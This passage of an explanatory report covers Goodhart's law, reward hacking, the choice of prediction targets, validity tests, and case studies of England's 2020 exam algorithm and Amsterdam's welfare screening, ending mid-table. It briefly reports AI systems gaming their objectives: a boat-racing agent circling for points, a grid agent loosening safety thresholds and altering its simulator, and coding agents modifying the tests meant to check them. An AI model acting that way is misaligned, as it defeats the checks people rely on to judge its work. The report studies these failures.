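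Their proofs assume that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption. When the goal and the error both follow a normal distribution and the goal varies more, raising the cut-off keeps improving the goal. For example, if the goal's variance is three times the error's and the two are independent, the goal averages about three-quarters of a very high cut-off. Yet the correlation between the goal and the proxy shrinks towards zero above the cut-off. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign, so a vanishing correlation among top scorers does not prove harm. They also construct a case in which large, heavy-tailed errors tend to accompany low values of the goal. In that case, raising the cut-off drives the goal down to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is somewhat lighter, so the weight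 of the tail does not determine the outcome on its own.

These results suggest that testing an objective before launch can miss rare errors. A trial of a thousand cases will probably miss an error that occurs once in a million, but a system that searches millions of options for the highest score may well find it. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well by exploiting a fault in its objective. In an OpenAI experiment that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention, a system playing a boat-racing game spun in circles to collect points and never finished the race.

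In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a designer would need to supply to make an objective safe if it scores outcomes and not the actions that led to them. The designer has to supply enough to identify a safe outcome and also alternatives, because many safe outcomes will turn out to be unattainable. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the designer needs to describe about a million of them. For an agent that writes the software for a power grid, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to describe millions or billions of outcomes.

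With less information than that, their theorem implies that a capable enough agent does worse than one acting at random. An untrained robot, for example, falls over, which is useless but harmless. The basic version of the theorem assumes that the agent can't infer anything about one outcome's value from another's. This is a very strong assumption, since someone who hates one blackout will probably hate the next. Marklund and colleagues relax it by grouping outcomes into clusters of equal value, but still treat the clusters as unrelated.

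### What each remedy takes for granted

The simplest remedy is to stop optimising early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that provably avoids the drop in true reward, but any such rule needs some limit on how far the proxy may differ from the true objective. The council should stop at five engineers, but nobody can calculate that from the number of repairs alone. Marklund and colleagues prove that, even with very little information about what people want, optimising some proxy by some limited amount will do better than not optimising at all. They call this Goldilocks' law, and their proof does not specify what that amount is.

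Developers of language models often penalise departures from known behaviour instead. They start with a base model and train a new one to maximise

E[*U*(π)] − β · *D*(π ‖ π₀),

where *U* is the proxy reward, π is the new model's behaviour and π₀ is the base model's. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how differently the two models choose their outputs, and β sets the size of the penalty. This works best if the base model is already good. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that a strong penalty otherwise keeps the new model near poor behaviour, while a weak one lets it exploit the proxy's errors.

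The effect of optimising a proxy also depends on how often its errors are extreme. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, loosening the penalty for departing from the base model can raise utility without limit. If errors are heavy-tailed, a model can get an enormous average reward with almost no penalty and be no more useful than the base model. Such a model behaves like the base model nearly all the time, but very occasionally produces an output with an extremely high proxy score.

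Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models and found that their scores were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for high-scoring text. The best was so improbable under the base model that using it 1% of the time would have brought a large penalty and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. This is reassuring about those two models, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of utility, and warn that future rewards could have heavier tails.

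A different penalty looks at the situations a system gets into, not only at its choice of actions. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reports that this led to higher true reward in every test environment, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) works out the worst case. Suppose the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of *r* under the old behaviour. A new behaviour raises the proxy by *p* standard deviations, and a statistic called χ² measures how far it departs from the old one. In standard deviations, the true reward then changes by at least

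*r* · *p* − √(1 − *r*²) · √(χ² − *p*²).

If *p* = 1 and χ² = 2, a correlation of 0.9 guarantees an improvement of at least 0.46, but a correlation of 0.6 allows a loss of up to 0.2. If χ² rises to 10 while *p* stays at 1, even a correlation of 0.9 allows a loss of up to 0.41. Using the formula to judge how far to trust a good pilot requires an estimate of *r*, which means measuring the true reward in at least a sample of cases.

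Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argue for updating the objective as circumstances change. The council would start by rewarding repairs, because an extra repairer is worth most when the split is two and eight, then check again every time the software moved someone, and stop at five and five. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that every step helps if the objective always counts the attributes that matter most at the margin, the machine wastes nothing, and it moves slowly compared with how often people check. If the machine might waste resources, the only safe choice in their model is to switch it off immediately, which gains nothing. The council could also approve several bad steps at monthly reviews before anyone noticed, because a boiler that misses its service in October may not fail until January.

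An algorithm can also allow for uncertainty about its objective. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes learning less from a reward wherever it is likely to be badly wrong. This depends on the uncertainty being high where the reward is wrong. If nobody has thought of servicing, the reward for repairs may not be marked as uncertain.

The last remedy is to add constraints. If a machine could hold every omitted attribute constant, any gain in a suitable proxy would be a gain in utility. But if servicing is held at eight engineers, the council has nobody to move to repairs, and utility stays at 2.77. Requiring at least three engineers on servicing works better, but only someone who had already thought of servicing would set that minimum. A general instruction to change as little as possible doesn't solve the problem either. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield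 point out that the robot's boxes might contain equipment for trauma patients, in which case the vase wouldn't matter.

Designers can add constraints as problems appear, but there are too many possible loopholes to list in advance. In Marklund and colleagues' power-grid example, an agent that must reduce outages and pass simulated tests does so by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and altering the simulator. Forbidding both would still leave other loopholes. Rewarding useful intermediate steps can also backfire. In a small model in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), even a slight reward for one means that the best-scoring strategy is to stay at that step and never go on to the goal.

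### Do real systems optimise this hard?

Many of these theorems describe what happens in the limit, which most algorithms never approach. A model that predicts costs for an extra-care programme only ranks members and cannot increase their bills, so its worst fault is likely to be a poor target, which is there from the first day. At the council, a manager would probably intervene long before servicing was down to one engineer.

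Experiments give the objection some support. Karwowski and colleagues collected 30,400 results from small simulated environments with randomly generated rewards, and true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. The effect was common but far from universal, and the rate in real systems could be quite different. Marklund and colleagues accept that most known cases of reward hacking are benign, and that designers can usually fix the objective afterwards.

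However, harm can begin well before the limit. Once more than eight engineers work on repairs, the council's tenants are worse off than at the start, and utility can still fall much further. If managers earn bonuses for completed repairs, they will add to the pressure from the software. Some systems do search hard enough to find loopholes. Marklund and colleagues cite recent reports of coding agents that modified the tests meant to check their work.

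The objection is therefore most convincing for an algorithm that ranks a short list while people watch the results, and least convincing for one that can try many actions and learn from its score. The council's software is between the two. Each time the council lets the software move more engineers, staff should count something the objective leaves out, such as the number of boilers overdue for a service.

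## Choosing the quantity the algorithm predicts

The council has promised that waiting times will depend on tenants' need, but its repairs database has no column for need. It records how long each job took, whether the tenant phoned again within a day, and the urgency code the call handler entered. An algorithm could learn to predict any of these. The length of a job has little to do with who is cold. Tenants phone again when they are desperate, but also when they speak good English and have time to wait on hold. The urgency code is closest to what the council wants, but it depends on how well the tenant described the fault, which the council wants the ranking to ignore. Label choice bias starts with this choice of column, and the council can still avoid it at this stage by choosing a different one.

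Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, divide the work into measurement and prediction. In measurement, developers decide how to approximate the construct from the records. In prediction, they train a model to estimate that approximation from what staff will know when they make the decision. The usual accuracy tests check only the prediction. A team that trains directly on the urgency code assumes that the code and the need are the same, and may not notice that this is a measurement decision.

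### Making do with the data

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, about how they choose a target variable. Most began with the columns they had and tried one after another as the target, hence the title's "bricolage", French for making do with what is at hand. Few had started with a construct and then collected data to measure it. Besides validity, the data scientists wanted a target that a model could predict well, that colleagues could understand, that would work in other schools or hospitals, and that took few resources to obtain.

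Many data scientists first borrowed a target or a measure of success from an earlier project. One was building an essay grader with a six-point scale and used the field's usual measure of accuracy, which produced a model that almost never gave a six. Some students submitted the same essay 30 to 60 times trying to get a perfect score. Other data scientists created a target by combining columns of data. To measure the "academic work ethic" of new university students, one predicted their school grades from their test scores and treated grades below the prediction as a sign of poor work ethic. The data scientist later taught some of these students and found that those with low work-ethic scores were more willing to copy homework. This is weak evidence for the measure because the data scientist knew the scores, but the predictions also matched which students stayed on and graduated.

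Another approach was to refine a definition case by case. One data scientist and a vet went through clinical notes to define diseases in pets, revising their rules 20 to 30 times until the rules misclassified only about a tenth of cases. Two interviewees had a trustworthy measure for only a few people, so they trained their models on a more widely available measure and checked the output against the trustworthy one. For example, one used pupils' performance in an early lesson as a proxy for reading ability, then compared the model's output with reading tests that a few schools had shared.

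Some data scientists replaced one target with another. One who wanted to predict complications of diabetes began with heart disease, found it hard to predict, and changed to kidney function. The new model was more accurate, partly because its inputs included kidney measurements closely related to the definition of the outcome. The data scientist accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, not to treat patients.

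Guerdan and colleagues found that interviewees were often flexible about validity but had fixed minimums for accuracy. One would go ahead only if a model's AUC reached 0.7. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who had the outcome than to one who did not, so guessing gets 0.5. A fixed minimum is understandable, because accuracy, unlike validity, comes as a single number. But it may lead a team to reject a good measure of need because it is hard to predict, and keep a worse one that is easy to predict. The interviewees came from the researchers' professional networks and described their own work, so the study can't show how common these habits are.

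### Five questions about re-arrest

A team can use social scientists' tests of construct validity before it trains a model. Coston and colleagues turn four of these tests into questions, and *Measurement as Bricolage* discusses a fifth, about consequences. The table applies the tests to re-arrest, the usual stand-in for reoffending when courts estimate the risk of releasing a defendant.

| Test | Question | Re-arrest as a measure of reoffending |
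|---|---|---|
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the construct, and nothing else? | It misses crimes that the police never detect and includes arrests of innocent people. |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with another measure of the same construct? | It should agree with measures that don't come from the police, such as surveys about people's own offences. |
| Discriminant validity | Can it be told apart from a related but different concept? | It should track what people do more closely than how heavily the police patrol their neighbourhood. |
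| Predictive validity | Does it forecast later events that the construct should lead to? | High scores should go with later harm that someone other than the police has recorded. |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people act on it? | Of two people who behave alike, judges may detain the one from the heavily policed neighbourhood. |

Asking the content question first saves effort, because criminologists can answer it in an afternoon without any data, while answering the question about consequences takes at least a pilot.

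Two measures can pass the convergent test because they share the same errors. Reconviction would probably agree well with re-arrest, but a conviction usually begins with an arrest, so both measures miss the same crimes. An independent measure is more useful. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites a study that estimated speeding from mobile phone movements. The police issued tickets at different rates in different neighbourhoods, even after the researchers adjusted for how much people were speeding in each.

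Child protection offers a better example of predictive validity than criminal justice does. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and one of its scores predicts whether a child will be removed from home. Removal depends on officials' decisions as well as on harm. But according to Coston and colleagues, the tool's developers showed that children with high scores were also more likely to go to hospital with an injury later. This supports the choice of target, because a hospital visit does not depend on the same officials. The score could still be biased, since it could predict injuries on average but overstate the risk for some families.

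A target that fails any of these tests needs replacing unless there is a very good reason to keep it, but passing them all does not prove that the target is valid.

### How earlier decisions distort the records

Even an accurately recorded outcome can be the wrong target if past decisions affected it. In the mid-1990s, researchers trained a neural network on records from hospitals around Pittsburgh to predict which pneumonia patients would die. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) recounts that the network learned to associate asthma with a low risk of death. The association was real because doctors had treated patients with asthma aggressively, which lowered their risk.

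Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die under ordinary care, compared with 10% of other patients. If the patients with asthma receive intensive care and only 5% of them die, a model that learns from the records will predict a 5% risk for them and 10% for everyone else. Both predictions are correct, but a hospital that used them to allocate intensive care would put patients with asthma last, and 20% of them would die. Tal points out that better data tends to make this problem worse, because the treatment did lower the risk for patients with asthma.

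The causal framework that Guerdan and colleagues published in 2023 traces how the records came about. It starts with measurement error, the systematic gap between the construct and the recorded proxy, which can occur even if decisions have no effect on the outcome. If they do have an effect, four more problems can follow:

- Intervention effects: a past decision changed the outcome, as intensive care did for the patients with asthma.
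- Selective labels: the records contain the outcome only for people who received a particular decision. Nobody learns whether a defendant would have committed a crime on bail if the judge refused bail.
- Selection bias: past decision-makers treated some groups differently, so the records contain too few outcomes for those groups.
- Confounding: something that nobody recorded, such as how ill a patient looked, influenced both the decision and the outcome.

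One interviewee in *Measurement as Bricolage* worked on a model meant to find patients at risk of coeliac disease among everyone who came to a general clinic. The model predicted test results accurately, but doctors had tested only patients who already seemed ill, so the team could not tell from the records how well it would work for the rest. The team looked for a solution and found none, so the interviewee gave up the project.

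Before choosing a target, developers must therefore decide which hypothetical outcome to predict. When an organisation offers help, this is usually what would happen to a person without it, *Y*(0), and when it grants an opportunity, such as bail or a loan, what would happen if the person received it, *Y*(1). Coston and colleagues explain that developers can estimate either outcome from past decisions if they have recorded everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. Otherwise, they can only calculate a range within which the risk probably lies. For instance, a hospital could estimate the risk asthma patients face under ordinary care using those who happened to receive it, but not if doctors gave ordinary care only to patients who looked well.

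### Comparing the candidates

Teams often have several columns of data that could plausibly serve as the prediction target. Guerdan and colleagues recommend outcome cross-validation in *Ground(less) Truth*. A team trains a model to predict one column and checks how well it predicts the others. If a model trained on re-referrals to a child-protection hotline also predicts hospital visits and foster placements, re-referral looks like a better target than if the model predicts only re-referrals.

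In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) compared possible prediction targets by testing whether each picks out similar patients in different racial groups. They used the records of 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half White, to test three targets: total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions. For the patients each target classed as high-risk, they trained a small network to compress and reconstruct the records, then estimated how much data it would need to learn the pattern in each racial group. With total costs, the estimates differed by 0.47 on a base-2 logarithmic scale, which means one group would need nearly 40% more data than the other. With chronic conditions, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

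This check needs only 3% of the available data, and it would have warned a developer against using costs. But it measures similarity between groups, not need. A column could pick out similar Black and White patients for a reason unrelated to their health, so the team still has to consider what the column measures.

### A statistical test for predicting the wrong thing

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) gives a procedure for testing discriminant validity. Suppose a law school wants to predict which applicants will succeed. Grades and passing the bar exam are permissible outcomes, meaning reasonable stand-ins for success, while race and gender are impermissible outcomes, which the scores should not predict. Some correlation with race may be unavoidable in an unequal society, so the test is only whether the scores predict the permissible outcomes better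 than the impermissible ones.

The audit requires scores from a finished model, records of both kinds of outcome for the same people, and an acceptable rate of false passes, usually 5%.

1. On a separate sample, fit a curve for each outcome that converts the score *s* into a probability, *p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*as* + *b*)). Each outcome gets its own *a* and *b*. This is called Platt scaling, and it lets the same score serve as a prediction of grades, race or anything else.
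2. For each person and outcome, calculate a loss, such as −ln of the probability that the curve gave to what actually happened. A lower loss means a better prediction.
3. With one permissible outcome, subtract its loss from the impermissible outcome's loss. With several, rank all the losses for each person from lowest to highest.
4. Test whether the differences tend to be above zero, using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. With several permissible outcomes, shuffle each person's losses among the outcomes many times, and check whether the impermissible outcome's average rank is higher than shuffling would produce.
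5. If the p-value is below the limit, the model passes. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

The null hypothesis is that the scores predict the impermissible outcome at least as well as a permissible one. Rejecting it is evidence that they predict the permissible outcome better. Failing to reject it may mean that the model is predicting the wrong thing, or only that the sample was too small.

Coston tried this on data from the US Law School Admission Council. The main model used students' admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether their first-year grades would be above the median. It passed for gender, which was the worst predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of students and the best predicted for 2.4%, but it did not pass for race, which was the best predicted for 91%. A second model, trained to make race hard to recover from its scores, did not pass for race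 either. Both models would have passed for race without the calibration step.

Because 93% of the students were White, a low loss for race does not by itself show that the scores predict race well. If the scores contained no information, every student would have, after calibration, a 93% predicted probability of being White and a 50% predicted probability of above-median grades. For the White students, the loss would be about 0.07 for race and 0.69 for grades. Race would look much better predicted than grades, even after calibration, although the scores predicted neither.

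The main model's AUC, which does not depend on how common an outcome is, was 0.89 for race and only 0.63 for first-year grades, so its scores contained a lot of information about race. The evidence against the second model is weaker, because its scores had a correlation of 0.10 with race and 0.16 with first-year grades, and the large White majority may account for much of its failure.

Coston also tested COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, on data from Broward County, Florida. She asked whether it predicted re-arrest better than it predicted being under 25 or being Black. It passed neither test. The p-value for age was about 1, though under-25s were a minority, so the same caution applies. For race it was 0.0255, just above the threshold of 0.025 that Coston used because she ran two tests. A result this close to the threshold is weak evidence either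 way. Even a clear pass would not have shown that re-arrest is a good measure of crime.

If a model does not pass, Coston recommends first collecting more data, then reconsidering the target. She warns against adjusting the model repeatedly until it passes, because some version will eventually pass by chance.

### When more information makes the ranking worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that giving a model every available feature can make the results worse when the target is a proxy. Data scientists often do this because they expect useless features to have no effect.

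Suppose people in every area commit an average of six offences a year, and each person's total next year will be halfway between their total last year and that average. The police make an arrest for half of all offences where Ann lives and for a fifth where Ben lives. They arrested each of them twice last year, so Ann probably committed about four offences and Ben about ten.

| | Arrests last year | Likely offences last year | Expected offences next year | Expected arrests next year |
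|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Ben | 2 | 10 | 8 | 1.6 |

A model that uses only past arrests gives Ann and the other person the same score. If developers add the neighbourhood, the model correctly predicts that Ann will be arrested more often, but a judge who reads this as a prediction of crime will think she is more dangerous. Adding the neighbourhood therefore makes the model better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime.

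To state the condition exactly, let *Y* be the true outcome, *Y*′ the proxy, *X* the features already in the model and *Z* the extra ones. Suppose each model makes the best possible prediction of *Y*′ from its features. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that adding *Z* changes the mean squared error on the true outcome by

*V* − 2*C*.

*V* is the extra variance in the proxy that *Z* explains, and it is never negative. *C* is the average covariance between the larger model's predictions and the true outcome among people with the same *X*. Adding *Z* therefore helps only if *C* is more than half of *V*. If *C* is zero or negative, adding *Z* makes the predictions worse on average unless it leaves them unchanged.

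Developers should therefore leave out a single feature that enters the model linearly if, among people who are otherwise alike, it is correlated with the proxy but either uncorrelated with the true outcome or correlated with it in the opposite direction. The usual advice to include every feature is right when the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise.

Developers can calculate an input's correlation with the proxy, but usually not its correlation with the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used simulation to address this. They trained two models on 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county. One used age and past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest happened in a heavily policed area. They then simulated future offences under a range of assumptions. The smaller model predicted these offences better whenever people arrested in heavily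 policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, and the larger model did better when they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The simulation cannot establish which assumption is true, but developers can use it to see what they would have to believe to justify including the neighbourhood.

Their second test used health data that included a more direct measure of need. The data came from the 2019 study of the US health care algorithm, in a synthetic version that protects patients' privacy. The researchers compared two models that predicted future costs. One used all 150 predictors, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model enrolled more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and also more Black patients. The researchers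 removed all 22 predictors together, so the comparison does not show which of them made the larger model's results worse.

If a better target is available for enough people, training on it is usually preferable. If it is available only for a small sample, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest using that sample to decide which features to keep.

### Need or benefit

The Camden trial suggested that the people who are worst off are not always those a programme can help. A team may therefore want to predict who would benefit from the programme, even if it can measure need perfectly.

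This question arises in cash transfer programmes, which reached 1.36 billion people in 2020, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026). Many programmes choose recipients with a proxy means test, a simple model that estimates how poor a household is from facts that are easier to collect than its income. They then fill their places starting with the households estimated to be poorest.

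Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, used data from a charity's cash programme in Kenya to train models that predicted how deprived a household was and how much it would gain from the money. They found that choosing households by deprivation alone was unattractive unless the planner had extremely redistributive preferences. The ranking by deprivation must therefore have differed from the ranking by gain, because otherwise choosing by deprivation would have suited every planner who cares about the poor.

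An invented example shows why the planner's preferences matter. A grant raises one household's monthly spending from $100 to $110. It raises another's from $200 to $230, because that household has a shop to invest in. A planner who values every dollar equally chooses the household with the shop. So does one who thinks a dollar is worth twice as much to the poorer household, since its $10 then counts as $20 against $30. A planner who thinks it is worth four times as much chooses the poorer household, by $40 to $30. (Economists call these multipliers welfare weights.)

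The Kenyan result comes from one programme, and Haushofer and colleagues report in the 2022 working paper that a planner using simpler prediction models could have reached a different conclusion. Predicted benefits are also harder to check than predicted poverty, which officials can confirm by visiting a household.

This is one reason to accept risk as a stand-in for benefit. *Annotation-Assisted Learning of Treatment Policies From Multimodal Electronic Health Records* (2025) summarises recent comparisons in which risk-based choices did well when benefit rose closely with risk, or when the sample was too small to estimate benefits well. For example, if a drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks in every kind of patient, it lowers a 40% risk by ten percentage points and an 8% risk by two, so ranking patients by risk also ranks them by benefit. To see the effect of a small sample, suppose a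 trial has 100 treated and 100 untreated patients in each of two groups, and around half of them have the outcome. The difference between the groups' treatment effects then has a standard error of about ten percentage points, so a real difference of five points would be too small to detect reliably, even though a 30-point difference in the groups' risk would be obvious.

Liu and colleagues add a moral reason for ranking by risk. People may believe that those in the worst position deserve help first, even if others would gain more from it. That is a legitimate aim, but a programme that adopts it should not also claim to be doing the most good with its budget. Risk is a poor proxy for benefit when the people at highest risk are too ill, or too short of other resources, for the help to work. If there has been a trial, evaluators can check for this by plotting the estimated effect against predicted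 risk. If the curve flattens or falls at the highest levels of risk, ranking by risk sends help to the wrong people.

The council can safely rank requests by risk, because an engineer's visit restores the heating in nearly every home, so the tenants who would suffer most without heating gain most from a visit. It still needs a column of data that records this risk for the algorithm to predict. The call handler who re-rates requests for the council's checks could also rate 500 old recordings by how much harm each tenant would have faced without heating. Staff could then compare the old urgency codes with these ratings, separately for tenants who needed an interpreter. If the codes are too low for those tenants, the council should train the algorithm on the ratings, even though it has far fewer of them.

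## Testing the objective before launch

The council has two candidate targets for its repair queue, the old urgency codes and the call handler's new ratings of harm. Staff can test both before adopting either. They can rank last winter's requests under each target, then let the algorithm rank new requests without anyone acting on the results, and finally try it on a few estates.

Before doing any of this, the council should write down which results would stop the launch, because people who have spent a year building an algorithm can usually find a reason to accept a disappointing result. The council's page already includes some limits, such as a median wait no more than three hours longer for tenants who need an interpreter. The council adds that the algorithm must do at least as well as the current ranking on all three statements. Call handlers make mistakes too, so an imperfect algorithm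 may still be an improvement. The council also names the person who will decide whether each result passes, and agrees that after a failure, staff will change the algorithm and test it again on unused cases.

### Replaying old cases

In a replay, staff apply each candidate objective to past cases and compare whom it would have chosen. The method is easiest to follow when the number of places is fixed. Suppose 1,000 of the council's tenants applied for a new boiler last year, and the council could afford 100. One candidate objective ranks homes by how many repair requests they will probably make over the winter. The other ranks them by how many days the boiler will probably be out of action, which a model can learn from the fault logs that boilers store. Staff train both models on earlier years only, so that neither has seen the winter it is predicting. They get these invented results:

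| | Tenants who need an interpreter | Other tenants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| On both lists | 6 | 58 | 64 |
| Only on the list by repair requests | 2 | 34 | 36 |
| Only on the list by days out of action | 18 | 18 | 36 |

Tenants who need an interpreter get 8 of the 100 boilers under the first objective and 24 under the second. The group gains 16 boilers overall, but 36 boilers go to different tenants, because some tenants in each group gain one while others lose one. The council should report both the 16 and the 36.

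The 64 homes on both lists get a boiler either way, so they can't help the council choose between the lists. Staff send a housing officer to the 72 homes on only one list, without telling her which list each came from. She finds that the household suffered badly from cold last winter in 22 of the 36 homes chosen by days out of action, and in 11 of the 36 chosen by repair requests. Chance would rarely produce such a large gap. Her visits are a better test than the repair log or the fault logs, because each model would have an advantage on the records it learned to predict.

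Staff should then vary the numbers that people chose. They could put both predictions on the same scale and rank homes by *w* × days + (1 − *w*) × requests, trying several values of *w*. If moving *w* from 0.5 to 0.6 changes two places, the exact weight hardly matters. If it changes 20 places, the panel of tenants, engineers and councillors should choose the weight and give its reasons. Staff should also repeat the count with 80 and 120 places to check whether a group's share depends on the cutoff.

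### Running silently, then for real

A replay can make an algorithm look better than it is by using information that arrived too late. For instance, some call handlers may correct the urgency code after the engineer has visited. The corrected code is in last winter's records, but the algorithm won't have it when it ranks a new request. A silent run reveals this problem by having the algorithm rank live requests for a month while staff schedule visits as usual, without seeing its ranking. Afterwards, the council compares the algorithm's order with the staff's, and the trained call handler re-rates the requests on which they differ most.

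A silent run puts no tenant at risk, but it can't show how staff and tenants will react, so the council also needs a limited pilot. It could randomly choose which estates use the new ranking for a month and compare their waiting times with those on the other estates. Staff need a rule for ending the pilot early, such as stopping if two households with a baby wait more than 48 hours.

### England's exam grades in 2020

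In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the coronavirus. About 275,000 students had been due to take A levels, the exams at 18 that universities use to select applicants. In *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), the exam regulator, Ofqual, describes how it produced grades without exams.

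Ofqual asked teachers to estimate each student's grade in each subject and to rank the students. The teachers' estimates were generous, and using them would have raised the share of A-level results at the top grade, A*, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. Some schools were also more generous than others, which would have been unfair to students at stricter schools. The education secretary had told Ofqual to keep the distribution of grades similar to previous years, so Ofqual needed a way to adjust the teachers' estimates.

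Ofqual consulted the public on five aims. The first was to give students the grades they would most likely have achieved in the exams, and another was to protect students from systematic advantage or disadvantage, whatever their background. Of those who responded, 89% agreed with the aims, but only 54% agreed with giving schools' past results more weight than teachers' grades, which Ofqual decided to do in most cases.

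The algorithm predicted a set of grades for each school and subject, then handed them out in the order of the teachers' ranking. In one of Ofqual's illustrations, 17 of a school's 89 students (19.1%) had got an A or better in a subject over three years. The algorithm adjusted this figure if the new students had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors. Suppose that, based on national records, 20% of the school's previous students were expected to get an A or better, and 24% of the new ones. The school's figure would rise by four points to 23.1%, or about seven students in a class of 30. The student whom teachers ranked eighth would get a B at best, regardless of the quality of her work.

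Ofqual tested 11 versions of the method by predicting the 2019 grades from earlier years. It chose one that was consistently among the most accurate and was practical for the exam boards to run. It also checked whether the errors were related to the proportion of girls, poorer students or ethnic minority students in a school, and found very small effects. In schools with at least ten students in a subject, the predictions were within one grade for more than 90% of students in 51 of the 55 A-level subjects tested.

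However, these figures depend on a ranking that nobody could have had in 2020. There were no teachers' rankings for 2019, so Ofqual ranked students by their actual exam marks. Earlier research found correlations of 0.76 to 0.85 between teachers' estimates and actual grades, so teachers' rankings would have contained errors that the replay left out. Ofqual acknowledged that its accuracy figures assumed correct rankings. "Within one grade" is also a loose standard, since it counts a student who deserved an A and got a B as a success, even if she lost a university place because of the B.

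Ofqual also treated small classes differently, because a school's past results are a poor guide to a class of four. It measured class size by the harmonic mean of this year's entry *n* and the past entry *m*, which is 2 / (1/*n* + 1/*m*). It used only teachers' grades when this mean was below 5, only the statistical prediction when it was above 15, and a blend of the two in between. For example, 8 students this year and 24 over the previous three years give a harmonic mean of 12, so teachers' grades got a weight of (15 − 12) / 10, or 30%.

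Because teachers were generous, this rule favoured students in small classes. Ofqual had expected this, and simulated three pairs of cut-offs on the 2019 data, assuming that teachers gave 30% of students a grade too high. With cut-offs of 5 and 15, the share of A-level results at A or better rose by 0.89 percentage points overall, but by 5 points in German, which many schools teach to only a few students. Ofqual could have cancelled the overall rise by marking down larger classes, but it chose to accept some grade inflation instead. Students in larger classes therefore weren't marked down to offset the small classes' gains, but they still had to compete for university places with students whose teachers' grades had stood. In the actual results, the share at A or better rose by 2.4 points, partly because Ofqual had also settled other doubtful choices in students' favour.

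Students received their A-level grades on 13 August. Ofqual stated that 96.4% of grades were within one grade of the teacher's, and that it had found no evidence of bias in the process. Most grades matched the teacher's, but Ofqual acknowledged that a significant proportion did not. The 3.6% that differed by two grades or more would be about 26,000 of some 718,000 results. On 17 August the government gave way and decided to award teachers' grades, according to a notice on the *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020). *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) confirms that students kept the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one.

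The algorithm had largely passed Ofqual's own tests, which checked whether errors balanced out across schools and types of student. Students wanted to know whether their grades reflected their own work, and better averages could not have shown this because the method never looked at that work directly. Many people saw the problem only when the results arrived, but Schools Week's *John Dickens – email search results* (2021) includes a message, apparently from before results day, warning that students would be "judged on their schools' prior attainment and not on individual merit". The message also objected that the method ignored recent improvement at a school. Ofqual had considered this and found that only 0.8% of schools improved by more than the national average two years running, too few to predict a trend reliably. That is a good statistical reason for leaving recent improvement out,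 but it does not help a strong student at a school that had just begun to improve.

The algorithm's grades may still have been closer than the teachers' grades to what students would have achieved. Nobody can know, because the exams never took place. But Ofqual could have shown the public the likely results for individuals much earlier. Using the 2019 replay, it could have published invented profiles of students who would lose two grades, with the reason for each, and asked whether people accepted such results. The gap between 89% support for the aims and 54% for the method was a sign that Ofqual needed to ask.

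### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's city government designed a test that its welfare algorithm could more easily fail. When a resident applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and may refer it to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019, the city began designing an algorithm called Smart Check to take over the first screening. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) presents a joint investigation of the project by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*.

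The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. Its data scientists trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits. They left out gender, nationality and age.

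To test for bias, the city had to decide what an equal result would be. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four measures for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged applicants with nothing to investigate | 39.6% | 33.3% |
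| Share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
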